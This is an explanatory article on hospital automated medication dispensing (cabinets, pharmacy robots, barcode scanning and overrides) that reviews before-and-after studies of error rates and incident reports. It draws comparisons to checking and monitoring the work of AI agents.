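# Automated medication dispensing: errors, workarounds and what they teach about deploying AI agents

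## How automated dispensing works and where people check it

Automated medication dispensing uses computer-controlled machines to store, pick, release and check medicines, mostly in hospitals. The main machine is the automated dispensing cabinet, a drug cabinet on or near a ward that releases medicines to authorised staff and records each removal. Hospitals first used these cabinets in the late 1980s, according to *Qualitative analysis to explore the barriers and facilitators* (Dalby, Alazab and Chaudhry, 2025), a study of the cabinets' introduction at a London-based hospital group. In its *Guidelines for the Safe Use of Automated Dispensing Cabinets* (2019), the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US safety organisation, calls them the primary means of drug distribution in most hospitals. They are still not widespread in Britain. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation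 and ongoing use* (Jung, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 54 papers on the cabinets, 23 from the United States and five from the UK.

This history is relevant to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions with limited human direction at each step. Given a batch of supplier invoices, for example, an agent might look up each order, compare the amounts, email the supplier about a mismatch and schedule the payments. Whoever delegates such work has to decide what to monitor, who checks the output, and how the work continues when the system is down. Hospitals have faced these decisions for decades in dispensing, a routine professional task that they have partly automated, and researchers have counted the mistakes.

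One large limit of this comparison is that a cabinet follows fixed rules, while an AI agent makes judgements. A cabinet drawer opens only if the drug is on the patient's approved list. An agent has to respond to requests that no rule covers, and it may respond differently the next time. Hospitals left most of the judgement in dispensing to people, so the measurements mainly concern machines that enforce rules and people who decide when to make exceptions.

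### Three kinds of machine

Before automation, pharmacy staff filled a cassette of single-dose packs for each patient and sent it to a cart on the ward (Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, *Problems Associated with Automated Dispensing Cabinets*, 2005). Wards also kept some drugs as floor stock. Hospitals added machines at different points in this process.

Pharmacy robots pick or pack each patient's doses centrally, and staff then carry them to the ward. Ahtiainen's Helsinki dissertation on hospital drug dispensing, *Teknologian hyödyntäminen lääkkeiden jakoprosessissa sairaalassa* (2026), describes robotic dispensing as fully automated and ward cabinets as semi-automated, because a nurse or pharmacist still puts the patient's doses together. Of the 30 studies in its systematic review, 19 dealt with ward-based systems, six with central ones and five with hybrids that combine the two.

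Ward cabinets differ in how much of the drug selection they leave to the nurse. Canadian Prescriber's Letter's *Automated Dispensing Cabinets and Devices* explains that controlled drugs may sit in compartments with locked lids, so that only one medicine is within reach, while other drugs may share an open grid. An open grid only narrows the choice, so the nurse still has to find the right pocket and read the label.

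Staff use barcode scanners to check drugs, not to move them. In barcode medication administration, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine at the bedside, and software compares both with the order. Pharmacies also use barcodes when they fill orders and restock cabinets.

### One dose, from order to bedside

*Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix A* (2015) is guidance for hospital inspectors from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US federal agency that runs the large public insurance programmes. It divides the medication process into five stages: prescribing, transcribing and verifying, dispensing and delivering, administering, and monitoring. Suppose a doctor on a medical ward prescribes piperacillin-tazobactam, a penicillin-family antibiotic.

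The order must include the patient's name, the drug, the dose, the route, the frequency and the prescriber's name, among other things. If the doctor types it into an ordering system, software checks it first. Such systems can warn of a possibly unsafe order, according to a later article in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, and the user can override the warning.

CMS expects a pharmacist to then review every order before the first dose leaves the pharmacy's control, except in emergencies. The pharmacist checks whether the drug, dose and route suit the patient, whether the drug duplicates another, whether it interacts with other medicines, foods or diseases, and whether the patient has an allergy that could rule it out, such as a penicillin allergy. When software flags a problem, the order waits until the pharmacist has reviewed the problem or the physician has helped to resolve it,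 according to Kendall Hunt's textbook chapter *Filling and Delivery of Medication Orders*. If a hospital's pharmacy closes at night, another qualified professional must review the orders, and a pharmacist must review them all again when the pharmacy reopens, according to *Effectively Managing Medications*, a summary of requirements from the US hospital accreditor Joint Commission.

Joint Commission's *Medication Dispensing*, the accreditor's guidance for small rural hospitals, rules out any blanket practice of verifying selected drugs automatically instead of having a pharmacist review the orders. It allows exceptions, such as an emergency department where one practitioner orders, prepares and gives the drug in person. Machines may therefore enforce the result of a pharmacist's judgement, but with few exceptions they may not replace it. An AI agent that reviewed orders would be doing the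 pharmacist's part of the job rather than the cabinet's.

The next step depends on where the drug is. If the pharmacy supplies it, a technician or a robot fills the order using barcodes, and a pharmacist verifies the result before it goes to the ward. If the ward cabinet already holds the antibiotic, nobody in the pharmacy handles this patient's dose. The check happened earlier, when somebody restocked the cabinet, and it covered a whole compartment at once. Pharmacy staff restock the cabinets in US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals, according to the VA inspector general's review *Pharmacy Automated Dispensing Cabinets Need Improved Monitoring for Accountability over High-Risk Medications* (2025). In the London group, a new team of porters took over putting medicines away. Without barcodes, restocking depends on one person's vigilance or on a second person's check, and one misplaced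 batch can reach every patient whose nurse opens that compartment.

When the dose is due, the nurse signs in at the cabinet, selects the patient and the drug, and takes the antibiotic from the drawer that opens. The cabinet checks the nurse's access rights, may check the drug against the patient's approved list, and logs the removal. Nurses in London initially had to queue at the machines. Software that let them enter requests in advance from a computer in the corridor helped reduce the queues.

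At the bedside, the nurse confirms the "five rights": the right patient, medication, dose, route and time. The nurse compares the wristband or another identifier with the administration record and the label, and a barcode scanner automates part of the comparison. CMS warns that a patient can still be harmed when all five are correct, because the mistake was made in prescribing or dispensing. Scanning has the same limitation because it checks the drug against the order without checking the order itself. If the pharmacist missed a penicillin allergy, the wristband and the vial will both match the order. The nurse is then the last person who can stop the dose, by looking for a documented allergy as part of the "right medication" check.

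After giving a medicine, staff watch for a reaction, and the pharmacy accounts for medicines that come back unused. A vial left in the patient's drawer may mean that the patient refused it, that staff withheld it for a clinical reason, or that a nurse forgot to give it.

### Profiled cabinets and the override

A setting determines whether a cabinet enforces the pharmacist's decision. In profiled mode, the cabinet normally releases only medicines that a pharmacist has approved for the selected patient. Once approved, an order becomes active in the patient's profile. The nurse then selects the patient, and the cabinet offers the medicines on that profile. VA hospitals typically use this setting for inpatients.

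A nonprofiled cabinet dispenses drugs without a pharmacist's review first. VA clinics use these cabinets where waiting for a review would make little sense, such as when an orthopaedic doctor takes out an injection for a patient with a painful joint and gives it immediately. The user has to enter a patient's name, but neither of the two brands that VA hospitals mainly use checks it against a list of real patients, so "John Doe" will open the drawer. Such a cabinet is more like a locked cupboard with an electronic logbook than a check on the drug. Evidence about "cabinets" therefore covers two quite different safeguards, and a study that doesn't specify the setting is hard to interpret.

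Even a profiled cabinet needs an override, a permitted function that lets a user bypass a system's check. In this case, it lets staff remove a drug before a pharmacist has reviewed the order. That review may take minutes that a patient in cardiac arrest doesn't have, and the Joint Commission does not expect review in advance where the delay could cause harm. Without an override, staff would have to either wait or keep an emergency supply outside the cabinet, where nothing records its use.

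The drawback is that the allergy check may come too late. The 2005 Pennsylvania article describes a patient who received two doses of piperacillin-tazobactam, one in the emergency department and one on a medical unit, both taken from a cabinet before the pharmacy had reviewed the order. The pharmacy then reviewed it and found a documented penicillin allergy. The patient had no serious reaction.

A cabinet also cannot distinguish an emergency from a busy afternoon. Hospitals can limit overrides to a list of drugs, as VA hospitals do, and a machine can enforce that list. The Pennsylvania article argued against lists because staff come to regard the listed drugs as always available, and it wanted overrides limited to emergencies instead. That is arguably the better rule, but only people can apply it, usually afterwards, from the log. The Joint Commission therefore requires hospitals with cabinets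 to review whether overrides were appropriate, and lets each hospital decide how often. The logs also need careful reading. As American Nurse's *Successful implementation of a five-character override in automatic dispensing cabinets* points out, taking a drug from a nonprofiled cabinet looks like an override, although such a cabinet shows no active orders or pharmacy verification to bypass.

### What counts as an error

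The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists, as cited in American Nurse, defines a medication error as any preventable event that may lead to inappropriate use of a medicine or to patient harm while a health professional controls the medicine. The word "may" makes the definition broad enough to include a wrong dose that a pharmacist catches or one that has no effect.

Errors can arise at any of the five stages, but some are more likely to reach the patient than others. *Medication‐related incidents at 19 hospitals* (Cottell, Wätterbjörk and Hälleberg Nyman, 2020) analysed 775 incident reports from Sweden and found that errors were equally common in prescribing and administering, but that administering errors reached patients more often. This is as one would expect, since a pharmacist and a nurse can still catch a bad prescription, while nobody checks an injection after it is given.

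The usual severity scale comes from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention, a US body. Its index, in the current version from NCC MERP (2022), runs from A to I:

| Category | What happened | Group |
|---|---|---|
| A | Conditions existed that could cause an error | No error |
| B | An error occurred but did not reach the patient | Error, no harm |
| C | It reached the patient and did no harm | Error, no harm |
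| D | It reached the patient, who needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it | Error, no harm |
| E | It may have contributed to temporary harm that needed treatment | Error, harm |
| F | It may have contributed to temporary harm that led to or prolonged a hospital stay | Error, harm |
| G | It may have contributed to permanent harm | Error, harm |
| H | The patient needed an intervention to stay alive | Error, harm |
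| I | It may have contributed to the patient's death | Error, death |

Harm here includes pain and emotional or psychological impairment. A forgotten dose counts as an error that reaches the patient. An escaped error passes every check and reaches the patient, so it falls somewhere from C to I. The two antibiotic doses in Pennsylvania would probably rate C or D.

The index grades errors only by their actual outcome, so researchers also count potential adverse drug events, which are errors that could have harmed a patient but did not, either by luck or because somebody caught them in time. They count errors that do cause harm separately, as preventable adverse drug events. A tenfold overdose of a blood thinner that a nurse notices in time is graded only B, but it is a potential adverse drug event. A vitamin tablet given an hour late gets a higher grade because it reached the patient, though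 it usually could not have harmed anyone. The distinction between actual and potential harm matters most for high-alert medications, which carry a heightened risk of serious harm when used in error.

Observation studies usually calculate an error rate by dividing the number of errors by the number of opportunities for error. Each dose given, and each dose due but omitted, counts as one opportunity. If a nurse gives 190 doses, 12 of them wrong, and omits ten, there are 22 errors in 200 opportunities, a rate of 11 per cent.

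The same errors give different rates when the denominator changes. If a patient receives ten medicines in a day and one is wrong, that is one error per ten medicines, or one per patient-day. *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?*, which compared two ways of entering orders, reported a rate per patient-day twice its rate per ordered medication. The Joint Commission's figure of about 6.5 errors per 100 admissions can't be compared directly with a per-dose rate, because one admission may involve dozens of doses.

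How a study defines an error can affect its error rate more than the choice of denominator. Before a Finnish university hospital introduced single-dose packs, Ahtiainen and colleagues recorded medication errors at 3.2 per cent and procedural errors, which are departures from the prescribed way of handling the drug, at 37.4 per cent. *How to get over with medication errors underestimation?*, an observation study of intravenous drugs on three stem-cell transplant wards, found at least one error in 98.8 per cent of doses. The paper attributes much of the difference between studies' error rates to definitions, since some researchers count poor sterile technique or a late dose as an error and others don't.

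### Observed and reported errors

An error rate also depends on how the errors were found. In direct observation, a researcher follows the nurse on the drug round, writes down each dose as the nurse gives it, and later compares the notes with the prescriptions. The systematic review *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients* treats this as the standard method, because people can only report errors that somebody has noticed. They also need time to file a report and must be willing to put a mistake on record.

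*Medication-related adverse events in health care*, an overview of the field, reports that active surveillance and computerised screening detect events at up to eight times the rate of voluntary reporting. Those methods search charts, interview patients or scan records for warning signs, so the figure doesn't apply directly to watching nurses on their rounds, though that also detects more than voluntary reporting does.

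Observation also misses some errors. The observer checks the dose against the prescription, so a nurse who correctly gives a drug that the doctor should never have ordered is recorded as making no error. The observed error rate therefore mainly measures errors in administering drugs, not in prescribing them. Observation is also expensive, so most studies cover a few wards for a short time, while reports accumulate across whole countries for years and include rare events that an observer would not happen to see.

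The literature disagrees about which errors the reports leave out. According to the overview, voluntary reports mainly catch latent problems and minor harm, and miss more serious events. *Medication Incidents Related to Automated Dose Dispensing in Community Pharmacies and Hospitals*, a study of Dutch reports, suggests the opposite: serious errors may be overrepresented because staff report what strikes them as extraordinary or important. Both could be true in different hospitals. Either way, nobody can calculate the real number of errors by multiplying the number of reports by a fixed factor. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. After a ward installs scanners, reports might go up because the scanners' warnings reveal mistakes that used to go unnoticed, even while fewer wrong doses reach patients.

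## Before-and-after studies of error rates

To find out whether a dispensing machine reduces errors, researchers count errors before and after installing it. But other things change between the two counts. Staff leave, a new manager arrives, patients are sicker in winter, and nurses may take more care when they know somebody is watching. A comparison ward that the researchers watch in the same way, but that doesn't get the machine, shows how far the error rate would have moved anyway, though few of the studies have one.

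### A cabinet in one of two intensive care units

*Automated drug dispensing system reduces medication errors in an intensive care setting* (Chapuis, Roustit and colleagues, 2010) compared two medical intensive care units in one department of a 2,000-bed university hospital in Grenoble, France. After a two-month observation period, the researchers randomly chose one unit, installed a dispensing cabinet there and left the other unit unchanged. They observed 1,476 medications for 115 patients, and expressed errors in picking, preparing and administering them as a percentage of the opportunities for error.

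Before the cabinet arrived, the error rate was 20.4 per cent in the study unit and 19.3 per cent in the control unit, a difference small enough to be chance. Afterwards it was 13.5 per cent in the study unit and 18.6 per cent in the control unit, falls of 6.9 and 0.7 percentage points. Whatever caused the small fall in the control unit presumably affected the study unit too, so the fairer estimate of the cabinet's effect is the difference between the two falls, 6.2 points, or about six fewer errors in every 100 opportunities for error.

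The correction is small here, but nobody could have known that in advance. If the control unit's rate had dropped to 14 per cent, the cabinet's net effect would have been only 1.6 points. Without a control unit, the study would have shown a 6.9-point reduction in both cases.

Choosing the unit at random also helps, because it means the hospital didn't give the cabinet to its keenest staff or to the unit with the worst recent record. That unit would probably have improved somewhat anyway, since unusually bad spells tend to end. PubMed, the US index of medical papers, classes the study as a randomised controlled trial, which is a generous label for a single random choice between two units. If an excellent senior nurse joined the study unit at the same time as the cabinet, the subtraction would attribute the nurse's effect to the cabinet. Randomising 20 units would tend to even out such accidents.

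Preparation errors fell significantly, and nurses' average rating of their working conditions rose from 1.0 to 2.5 on a four-point scale. But errors that caused harm did not fall. Most of the recorded errors were category C, meaning they reached the patient but did no harm.

Harmful errors may have been too rare for the Grenoble study to detect a change, since its 1,476 medications were spread over two units and two periods, an average of about 370 per unit in each period. Alternatively, the cabinet may not prevent the kinds of error most likely to cause harm. Tu, Shan and colleagues (2023) take this second view in *Reducing Medication Errors by Adopting Automatic Dispensing Cabinets in Critical Care Units*. They point out that most errors that could harm patients came from nursing practice after the drug had left the cabinet, such as running an infusion at the wrong rate or giving a drug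 by the wrong route. Both explanations may be right, but the second is more discouraging because it implies that a larger study would also find no reduction in harmful errors.

### Reported errors in a Korean emergency department

A newer study, *Impact of a Hospital Information System-Integrated Automated Dispensing Cabinet on Medication Use* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger drop. It examined the emergency department of a 900-bed hospital in Incheon, South Korea, which installed a cabinet in November 2019. Before then, the central pharmacy filled each prescription and sent the drugs over, while nurses took urgent drugs from a storeroom without a pharmacist's confirmation. Afterwards, prescriptions went electronically to the cabinet, which released drugs to authorised nurses for their own patients. The median time from prescription to delivery fell from about 47 minutes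 to four.

In the Korean study, staff reported 41 medication errors in the second half of 2019 and 14 in the first half of 2020, a fall of two-thirds. The Grenoble unit's error rate fell by a third, but the two results are not directly comparable because the Korean figures are counts of staff reports, with no observer and no comparison department.

A breakdown by drug partly makes up for the missing control. The cabinet held frequently used medicines, and the pharmacy continued to supply the rest. Reported errors with drugs in the cabinet fell from 13 to two, while errors with other drugs fell only from 11 to ten. If staff had stopped filing reports, or if the pandemic had emptied the department, both numbers should have dropped substantially. This is the best evidence in the paper that the cabinet made a difference. The numbers are small, though, and nobody can convert them into rates without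 a count of doses for each group.

These two groups also leave out delivery errors, such as drugs sent to the wrong ward, which account for 15 of the 27 errors that disappeared. The groups add up to 24 of the 41 earlier errors and 12 of the 14 later ones, and the remaining 17 and two match the paper's totals for delivery errors. A drug that no longer has to travel from the pharmacy for each patient can't go astray on the way. That is a benefit, but it doesn't mean that anyone became better at choosing the right drug. Errors in drug selection rose from three to five.

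Lim and colleagues acknowledge that reports miss many errors. They suggest that the cabinet may have made staff more aware of errors and readier to report them, in which case the true fall would be even larger. But reports could also have fallen because staff caught fewer errors, rather than because they made fewer. Of the 41 earlier errors, 36 never reached a patient, so somebody must have caught them. Two people see the drug when a pharmacist fills an order and a nurse receives it, but when a nurse takes it from a cabinet alone, there may be nobody else to notice and report the wrong vial.

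The pandemic also complicates the comparison, because the later period covers its first months. Incheon had only 341 confirmed cases in that half-year, and the department's bed use barely changed, from 81.0 to 77.9 per cent. Prescriptions fell from about 384 a day in autumn 2019 to 368 a day the following May and June. That 4 per cent drop can't explain a two-thirds fall in errors. Staffing, the severity of illness and the willingness to fill in forms could still have changed without affecting these figures, a possibility acknowledged in the paper. But errors were still below the original level in late 2023, which a temporary disruption in 2020 would not explain. A smaller flaw is that the "before" period ran to the end of December 2019, so it included the weeks when the department was installing the cabinet.

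None of the 55 errors reported before or after the cabinet was introduced harmed a patient or required extra monitoring, so the study can't show whether the cabinet prevented harm.

### Cabinets with and without an electronic order

Two studies that relied on direct observation came to opposite conclusions, and the likeliest reason is what else the hospital installed.

Cousein, Mareville and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of automated drug distribution systems on medication error rates*, accompanied nurses on drug rounds in a 40-bed geriatric unit in Valenciennes, France. At first, the nurses copied paper prescriptions onto a sheet and prepared the drugs from a large ward stock. By the second observation period, doctors entered orders on a computer and pharmacists checked them. A robot packed most of each patient's doses in labelled bags, and a cabinet supplied drugs ordered outside the robot's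 working hours. The error rate fell from 10.6 to 5.0 per cent of opportunities for error.

The proportional fall was larger than in Grenoble, but it resulted from the whole package of changes, in which the cabinet was secondary. The study also had no control unit, and 16 months separated the two observation periods.

The results differed by type of error. Wrong drugs fell from 18 to one and wrong doses from 15 to four, but omitted doses only fell from 34 to 32, and by the end they made up more than three-quarters of all errors. A robot that packs the right tablet in a labelled bag makes it hard to give the wrong one, but doesn't help when a tablet is missing from the bag. Some doses were omitted because a doctor wrote a new order after the pharmacy had prepared the day's drugs. Nurses were supposed to take the missing drug from the cabinet or contact the pharmacy, but didn't always do so.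 Other omissions were probably not mistakes, because a nurse may have judged that the patient didn't need the dose.

Four doctors rated how serious each error could have been, without knowing which period it came from. They thought that 47 per cent of the errors in the first period and 44 per cent in the second would have called for monitoring or treatment. Since the overall error rate had halved, potentially serious errors must have fallen too, from roughly 5 per cent of opportunities to about 2 per cent. This is more encouraging than the Grenoble result, although the doctors rated potential rather than actual harm.

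In the same paper, the size of the improvement depends on what counts as an error. Under the old system, many tablets had lost their packaging by the time they reached the bedside, so the nurse could not identify them. If each of these counts as an error, the error rate in the first period is 49.0 per cent instead of 10.6, and the improvement is 90 per cent instead of 53.

*Improving the safety and efficiency of nurse medication rounds* (Cottney, 2014) tested a cabinet on its own, in a 21-bed mental health ward in east London. Pharmacists observed 60 drug rounds before the cabinet was introduced and another 60 after nurses had had two months to get used to it. They recorded 138 errors in 1,542 opportunities before (8.9 per cent) and 137 in 1,895 after (7.2 per cent). The fall narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.065).

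Even if the fall in the error rate was real, it did little for patients. Errors too slight to affect a patient fell from 55 to 35. All other errors rose from 83 to 102, in line with the number of doses, and stayed at 5.4 per cent of opportunities for error. Two of the later errors were serious, compared with none before.

The ward's doctors still wrote prescriptions by hand, and the cabinet had no link to them. It guided nurses to the drug they selected, but it could not detect a wrong selection caused by misreading the chart, because it had no order to check against. Cottney therefore expected better results from a cabinet that worked with electronic prescribing and barcode scanning. The cabinet did save about 66 minutes of nursing time a day on the ward, and a hospital might reasonably buy one for that alone.

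Dispensing cabinets do not save time in every hospital. In *Implementation of an Automated Dispensing Cabinet System*, Wang, Tsan and Chen (2021) timed nurses in three units of a Taipei hospital and found that preparing one patient's drugs took longer with the cabinets in all three. In one unit the average rose from 0.4 to 2.1 minutes. Without barcode scanners, the nurses did their full routine of checks twice, at the cabinet and again before giving the drug.

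Most studies that rely on incident reports from a few wards record too few errors to support firm conclusions. Wang and colleagues counted 12 reported events in the year before the cabinets were installed and eight in the year after. *Impact assessment of an automated drug-dispensing system in a tertiary hospital* (de-Carvalho, Alvim-Borges and Toscano, 2017) found a fall from 2.25 to 1.46 events a month in an 11-bed cardiology unit in São Paulo. Neither change was statistically significant, but both studies were too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit.

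In the study by Tu and colleagues, in Taiwanese intensive care units with 116 beds, reported dispensing errors fell from eight to zero, a statistically significant change, while errors in preparing and administering drugs rose from 17 to 22, which was not significant. Dispensing errors fell to zero partly because pharmacists now restocked cabinets instead of dispensing most doses one by one. If a nurse took the wrong drug from a drawer, the mistake would presumably count as a preparation and administration error. Those errors fell from nine to five for drugs kept in the cabinets, so they rose from eight to 17 for all other drugs. The rise may be due to chance, but a hospital that tracked only the drugs in its new cabinets would have missed it.

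*Automated dispensing cabinets and nurse-related medication errors in inpatient settings* (Osman, Isleem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies published between 2008 and 2025. Cabinets were generally associated with fewer reported errors, particularly omissions, wrong drugs and wrong doses, but the size of the reduction varied widely. The reviewers did not calculate an average effect because the designs and measures differed too much, and they describe the evidence as largely observational, with inconsistent definitions of error. Their caution seems right, because averaging the results from Valenciennes and east London would combine a cabinet linked to the patient's order with one that isn't, and the result would not describe either.

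### Scanning every dose or one per batch

*Medication Dispensing Errors and Potential Adverse Drug Events* (Poon, Cina and colleagues, 2006) is the largest of these studies to inspect doses directly. It took place in the central pharmacy of a 735-bed US teaching hospital that dispensed about 5.9 million doses a year. A research pharmacist inspected 115,164 doses before the pharmacy introduced barcodes and 253,984 afterwards. A technician had already filled each order and a staff pharmacist had checked it, so the study counted errors that the pharmacy's own checks had missed. Nurses typically intercept about a third of such errors before they reach a patient.

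The main measure was "target" errors, the kinds that barcodes should prevent: the wrong drug, strength or formulation, or an expired drug. These fell from 0.37 per cent of doses before barcodes to 0.06 per cent after. If those rates held all year, they would mean about 22,000 target errors before and 3,500 after. Target errors that could have harmed a patient, called potential adverse drug events, fell from 0.17 to 0.04 per cent of doses.

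The pharmacy ran three processes side by side, with barcode use varying by drug. The differences between these processes are the most useful part of the study.

| | Carousel | Two-day fill | Alternate zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs handled | Common and compact | Less common | Common, but bulky or refrigerated |
| Stocking | Staff scan one dose per batch | By hand, no scan | By hand, no scan |
| Retrieval | Machine directs the technician to the compartment | By hand | By hand |
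| Scan when filling an order | One dose per batch | Every dose | One dose per batch |
| Change in target errors | Down 93% | Down 96% | Down 60% |
| Change in target potential adverse drug events | Down 86% | Down 97% | Up 2.4-fold |

According to the paper's abstract, two of the processes required staff to scan all doses, and these cut target errors by 93 to 96 per cent. The methods section shows that only the two-day fill required a scan of every dose. The carousel, a large storage and retrieval machine, needed only one scan per batch when staff filled orders. Scanning every dose worked best, but scanning one dose per batch also worked well where the pharmacy had other ways to ensure that the rest of the batch was the same drug.

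The alternate zone had no such means. Suppose a ward cabinet needs ten vials of heparin, a blood thinner, and somebody has put a few vials of a stronger version on the same shelf. The technician picks up ten vials and scans one of the correct ones, and the software approves the order. The other nine are not scanned, so a wrong vial among them gets through unless the pharmacist sees it. The vials then go into a shared compartment in the ward cabinet, from which nurses take doses for any patient. All 13 of the potentially life-threatening target errors in the barcode period came from this process, and they involved high-risk intravenous drugs such as heparin.

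It is less clear why potentially harmful errors rose above their earlier level. Mixed-up shelves and a single scan explain how errors got through, but the shelves had been just as open to mix-ups before scanning began. Poon and colleagues mention overreliance on the technology, which could account for a rise if technicians and pharmacists looked less carefully at a batch that had passed the scan. They also report two problems that the hospital's team found in the alternate zone. Technicians handling several drugs at once could mix them up after scanning. And when a barcode was hard to scan, technicians could paste its number into the software instead, a workaround that bypassed the check.

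The evidence best supports the explanation based on unscanned stocking and manual retrieval, because the carousel provides a comparison. Carousel staff also scanned one dose per batch and had as much reason to trust the scanner, yet their potentially harmful errors fell by 86 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because the two processes handled different drugs. To address the mix-ups after scanning and the pasted numbers, the hospital disabled pasting, limited technicians to one order per trip to the shelves, and asked its software supplier to require a scan of every dose. But the paper doesn't report how many errors either problem caused. Nobody measured how carefully the staff looked at the drugs, so overreliance remains a conjecture in this case.

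Some of the rise may also be due to chance. Drugs in the alternate zone often left the pharmacy in batches, so one wrong batch could add several wrong doses to the count. The 13 life-threatening errors may have come from only a few incidents. The paper's significance test (p = 0.014) treats each dose as independent, which makes the increase look more certain than it is.

Target errors fell by 60 per cent while potential adverse drug events more than doubled, probably partly because of how the two were defined. An expired drug counted as a target error but never as a potential adverse drug event, and the barcode system eliminated expired drugs. New and potentially harmful cases of wrong drugs and wrong doses appeared in the alternate zone. Anyone who looked only at the total number of target errors would have concluded that the process had become much safer.

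Errors that a barcode can't detect did not fall much, and some became more common. In the alternate zone, staff failed to attach labels warning against giving a certain strength of potassium chloride through a peripheral vein, which increased non-target potential adverse drug events 13.5-fold. In the two-day fill, labelling errors more than doubled, mostly because of missing refrigeration labels. Across the whole pharmacy, target errors fell by 85 per cent but dispensing errors of all kinds by only 36 per cent. The study had no control pharmacy, covered only weekday daytime shifts and left out controlled drugs. Even so, a general trend is unlikely to explain a drop of more than 90 per cent in two processes, and the researchers found no significant drift over time within either period.

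An accountant who uses an AI agent to process invoices could also check either all of them or a sample, such as one in 50. A random sample gives a sound estimate of the agent's error rate, but it doesn't catch errors in the other 49 invoices, and it is evidence that they are correct only to the extent that they resemble the one reviewed. The carousel made its batches uniform by controlling what went into each compartment. An agent's outputs are less uniform because it interprets each invoice separately, and it may handle 49 ordinary ones correctly and misread the one with an unusual discount. One approved invoice is therefore weaker evidence about the next than one scanned vial from a well-controlled compartment. Where a single mistake could be costly, as with a large payment to a new supplier, it makes sense to check every case of that type and sample the rest.

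### Barcodes at the bedside and in series

Some of the same researchers later studied bedside scanning in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon, Keohane and colleagues, 2010). They observed 14,041 administrations in an academic medical centre that was introducing barcode checks together with an electronic administration record. The error rate, excluding doses given early or late, was 11.5 per cent on units without the system and 6.8 per cent on units with it. The rate of potential adverse drug events fell from 3.1 to 1.6 per cent. Transcription errors, which had affected 6.1 per cent of the orders reviewed, disappeared, as one might expect when staff no longer have to copy orders by hand.

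Early and late doses became 27 per cent less frequent, but potential adverse drug events due to timing did not change significantly. The system may mostly have prevented delays that were unlikely to harm patients.

*Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) covers seven years at a 2,202-bed hospital in Taiwan that added cabinets, then barcodes, then drawers that light up and unlock to guide pharmacy staff to the right drug. Reported dispensing errors fell from 0.0063 per cent of medication orders to 0.0038 per cent with cabinets, 0.0035 per cent with barcodes and 0.0014 per cent with the guided drawers. The drop from cabinets to barcodes was not significant. No reported event caused harm, even before the cabinets were added, and at least 97 per cent of reported events were in category A, which covers conditions that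 could lead to an error rather than actual errors.

Before the US pharmacy had barcodes, an inspector there found dispensing errors of all kinds in 0.88 per cent of doses, about 140 times the Taiwanese hospital's initial rate. Part of the gap comes from different definitions and denominators, and part may reflect a better pharmacy, but it is hard to believe that one hospital made 140 times as many mistakes as the other. Most of the gap is probably due to the inspector looking for errors, while the Taiwanese hospital relied on staff to report them. The Taiwanese figures may well show an improvement, but only if staff were as willing to report errors in 2023 as in 2017.

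### Fewer errors and less harm

A before-and-after study can show that an error rate changed when a machine was introduced. With a control unit, as in Grenoble, it can also give a reasonable estimate of how much of the change was due to the machine. An easier substitute is to compare the errors the machine should prevent with those it shouldn't affect. The breakdown by drug in Incheon and the three pharmacy processes in the United States both allow this comparison. A company introducing an AI agent could get a similar estimate with little extra work by deploying it first in a randomly chosen half of its offices and counting errors in all of them before and after.

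None of these studies showed a fall in actual harm. In Grenoble, errors causing harm did not decrease. In Incheon and at the hospital studied by Yu and colleagues, no reported error had caused harm. The US pharmacy study could measure only potential harm because the inspector sent back every wrong dose, as was ethically required. An earlier Canadian review cited by de-Carvalho and colleagues also found no clear evidence that dispensing devices reduced harmful errors.

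Sample size is one reason. Before their study, Cousein and colleagues calculated that they would need 587 opportunities in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 12 to 7.2 per cent. If one dose in 1,000 caused harm and a machine halved that rate, the same formula would give about 47,000 doses in each period. The London ward gave about 115 doses a day, so observers would have to watch every dose there for more than a year before the cabinet arrived and more than a year after.

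Researchers use potential adverse drug events instead because they are more common, but identifying them depends on clinicians' guesses about what would have happened. The two doctors who rated each error in the pharmacy study agreed closely, but they were applying shared written criteria, and their agreement doesn't show that the criteria predict injuries. A potential event also becomes harmful only if nobody intervenes. If nurses were already catching most of the dangerous errors that a scanner now prevents, the scanner would greatly reduce potential events but barely change the number of injuries.

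The other reason is that machines remove some kinds of error more easily than others. They are good at catching mismatches between a drug and a record, such as the wrong tablet or the wrong strength. A cabinet or pharmacy scanner has no mismatch to detect when an infusion runs too fast, nobody fetches a dose or nobody attaches a warning label. If the remaining errors are the more dangerous ones, the error rate can fall by half while the number of injured patients stays much the same. The error total is therefore a poor guide to safety unless a study also reports which kinds of error remain and how serious they are.

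## Incident reports and the new errors they reveal

Unlike error counts, incident reports often show how a nurse came to be holding the wrong vial, because the person who files one usually describes what the doctor ordered, what the patient received and where the mix-up began. Hospitals in Pennsylvania send such reports to a state system, whose analysts wrote about dispensing cabinets in 2005 and bedside barcodes in 2008. Most of the errors they describe are familiar, such as wrong drugs and wrong doses, but the machines had changed how these errors happened.

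### Wrong drugs from a working cabinet

On many cabinets, the nurse chooses a drug from an alphabetical list on a screen. Drugs with similar names appear close together, even if they have different uses. The 2005 article in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes an intensive care unit where staff confused diazepam, a sedative, with diltiazem, a heart drug, three times. One patient received diazepam at the diltiazem dose. In another case, a doctor noticed the amber colour of the vial while the nurse was drawing up the drug.

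The cabinet worked as designed in these cases. The nurse selected the wrong line, and the drawer that opened held the drug named on that line. But the nurse believed the selection was right, took the open drawer as confirmation, which an ordinary shelf wouldn't have given, and didn't read the label. The unit's cabinet was nonprofiled, and a profiled one would probably have prevented the mix-up.

In a restocking error, the nurse selects the right drug and the right drawer opens, but somebody has filled it with the wrong drug. In one Pennsylvania hospital, a nurse found 4 mg injections of hydromorphone in the compartment for 4 mg injections of morphine. Hydromorphone is several times more potent, and two patients may already have received it. Another hospital put tizanidine, a muscle relaxant, in the compartment for tiagabine, an epilepsy drug. The names look alike and the usual starting doses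 are similar, so nobody noticed for days. One patient received four wrong doses, without ill effects.
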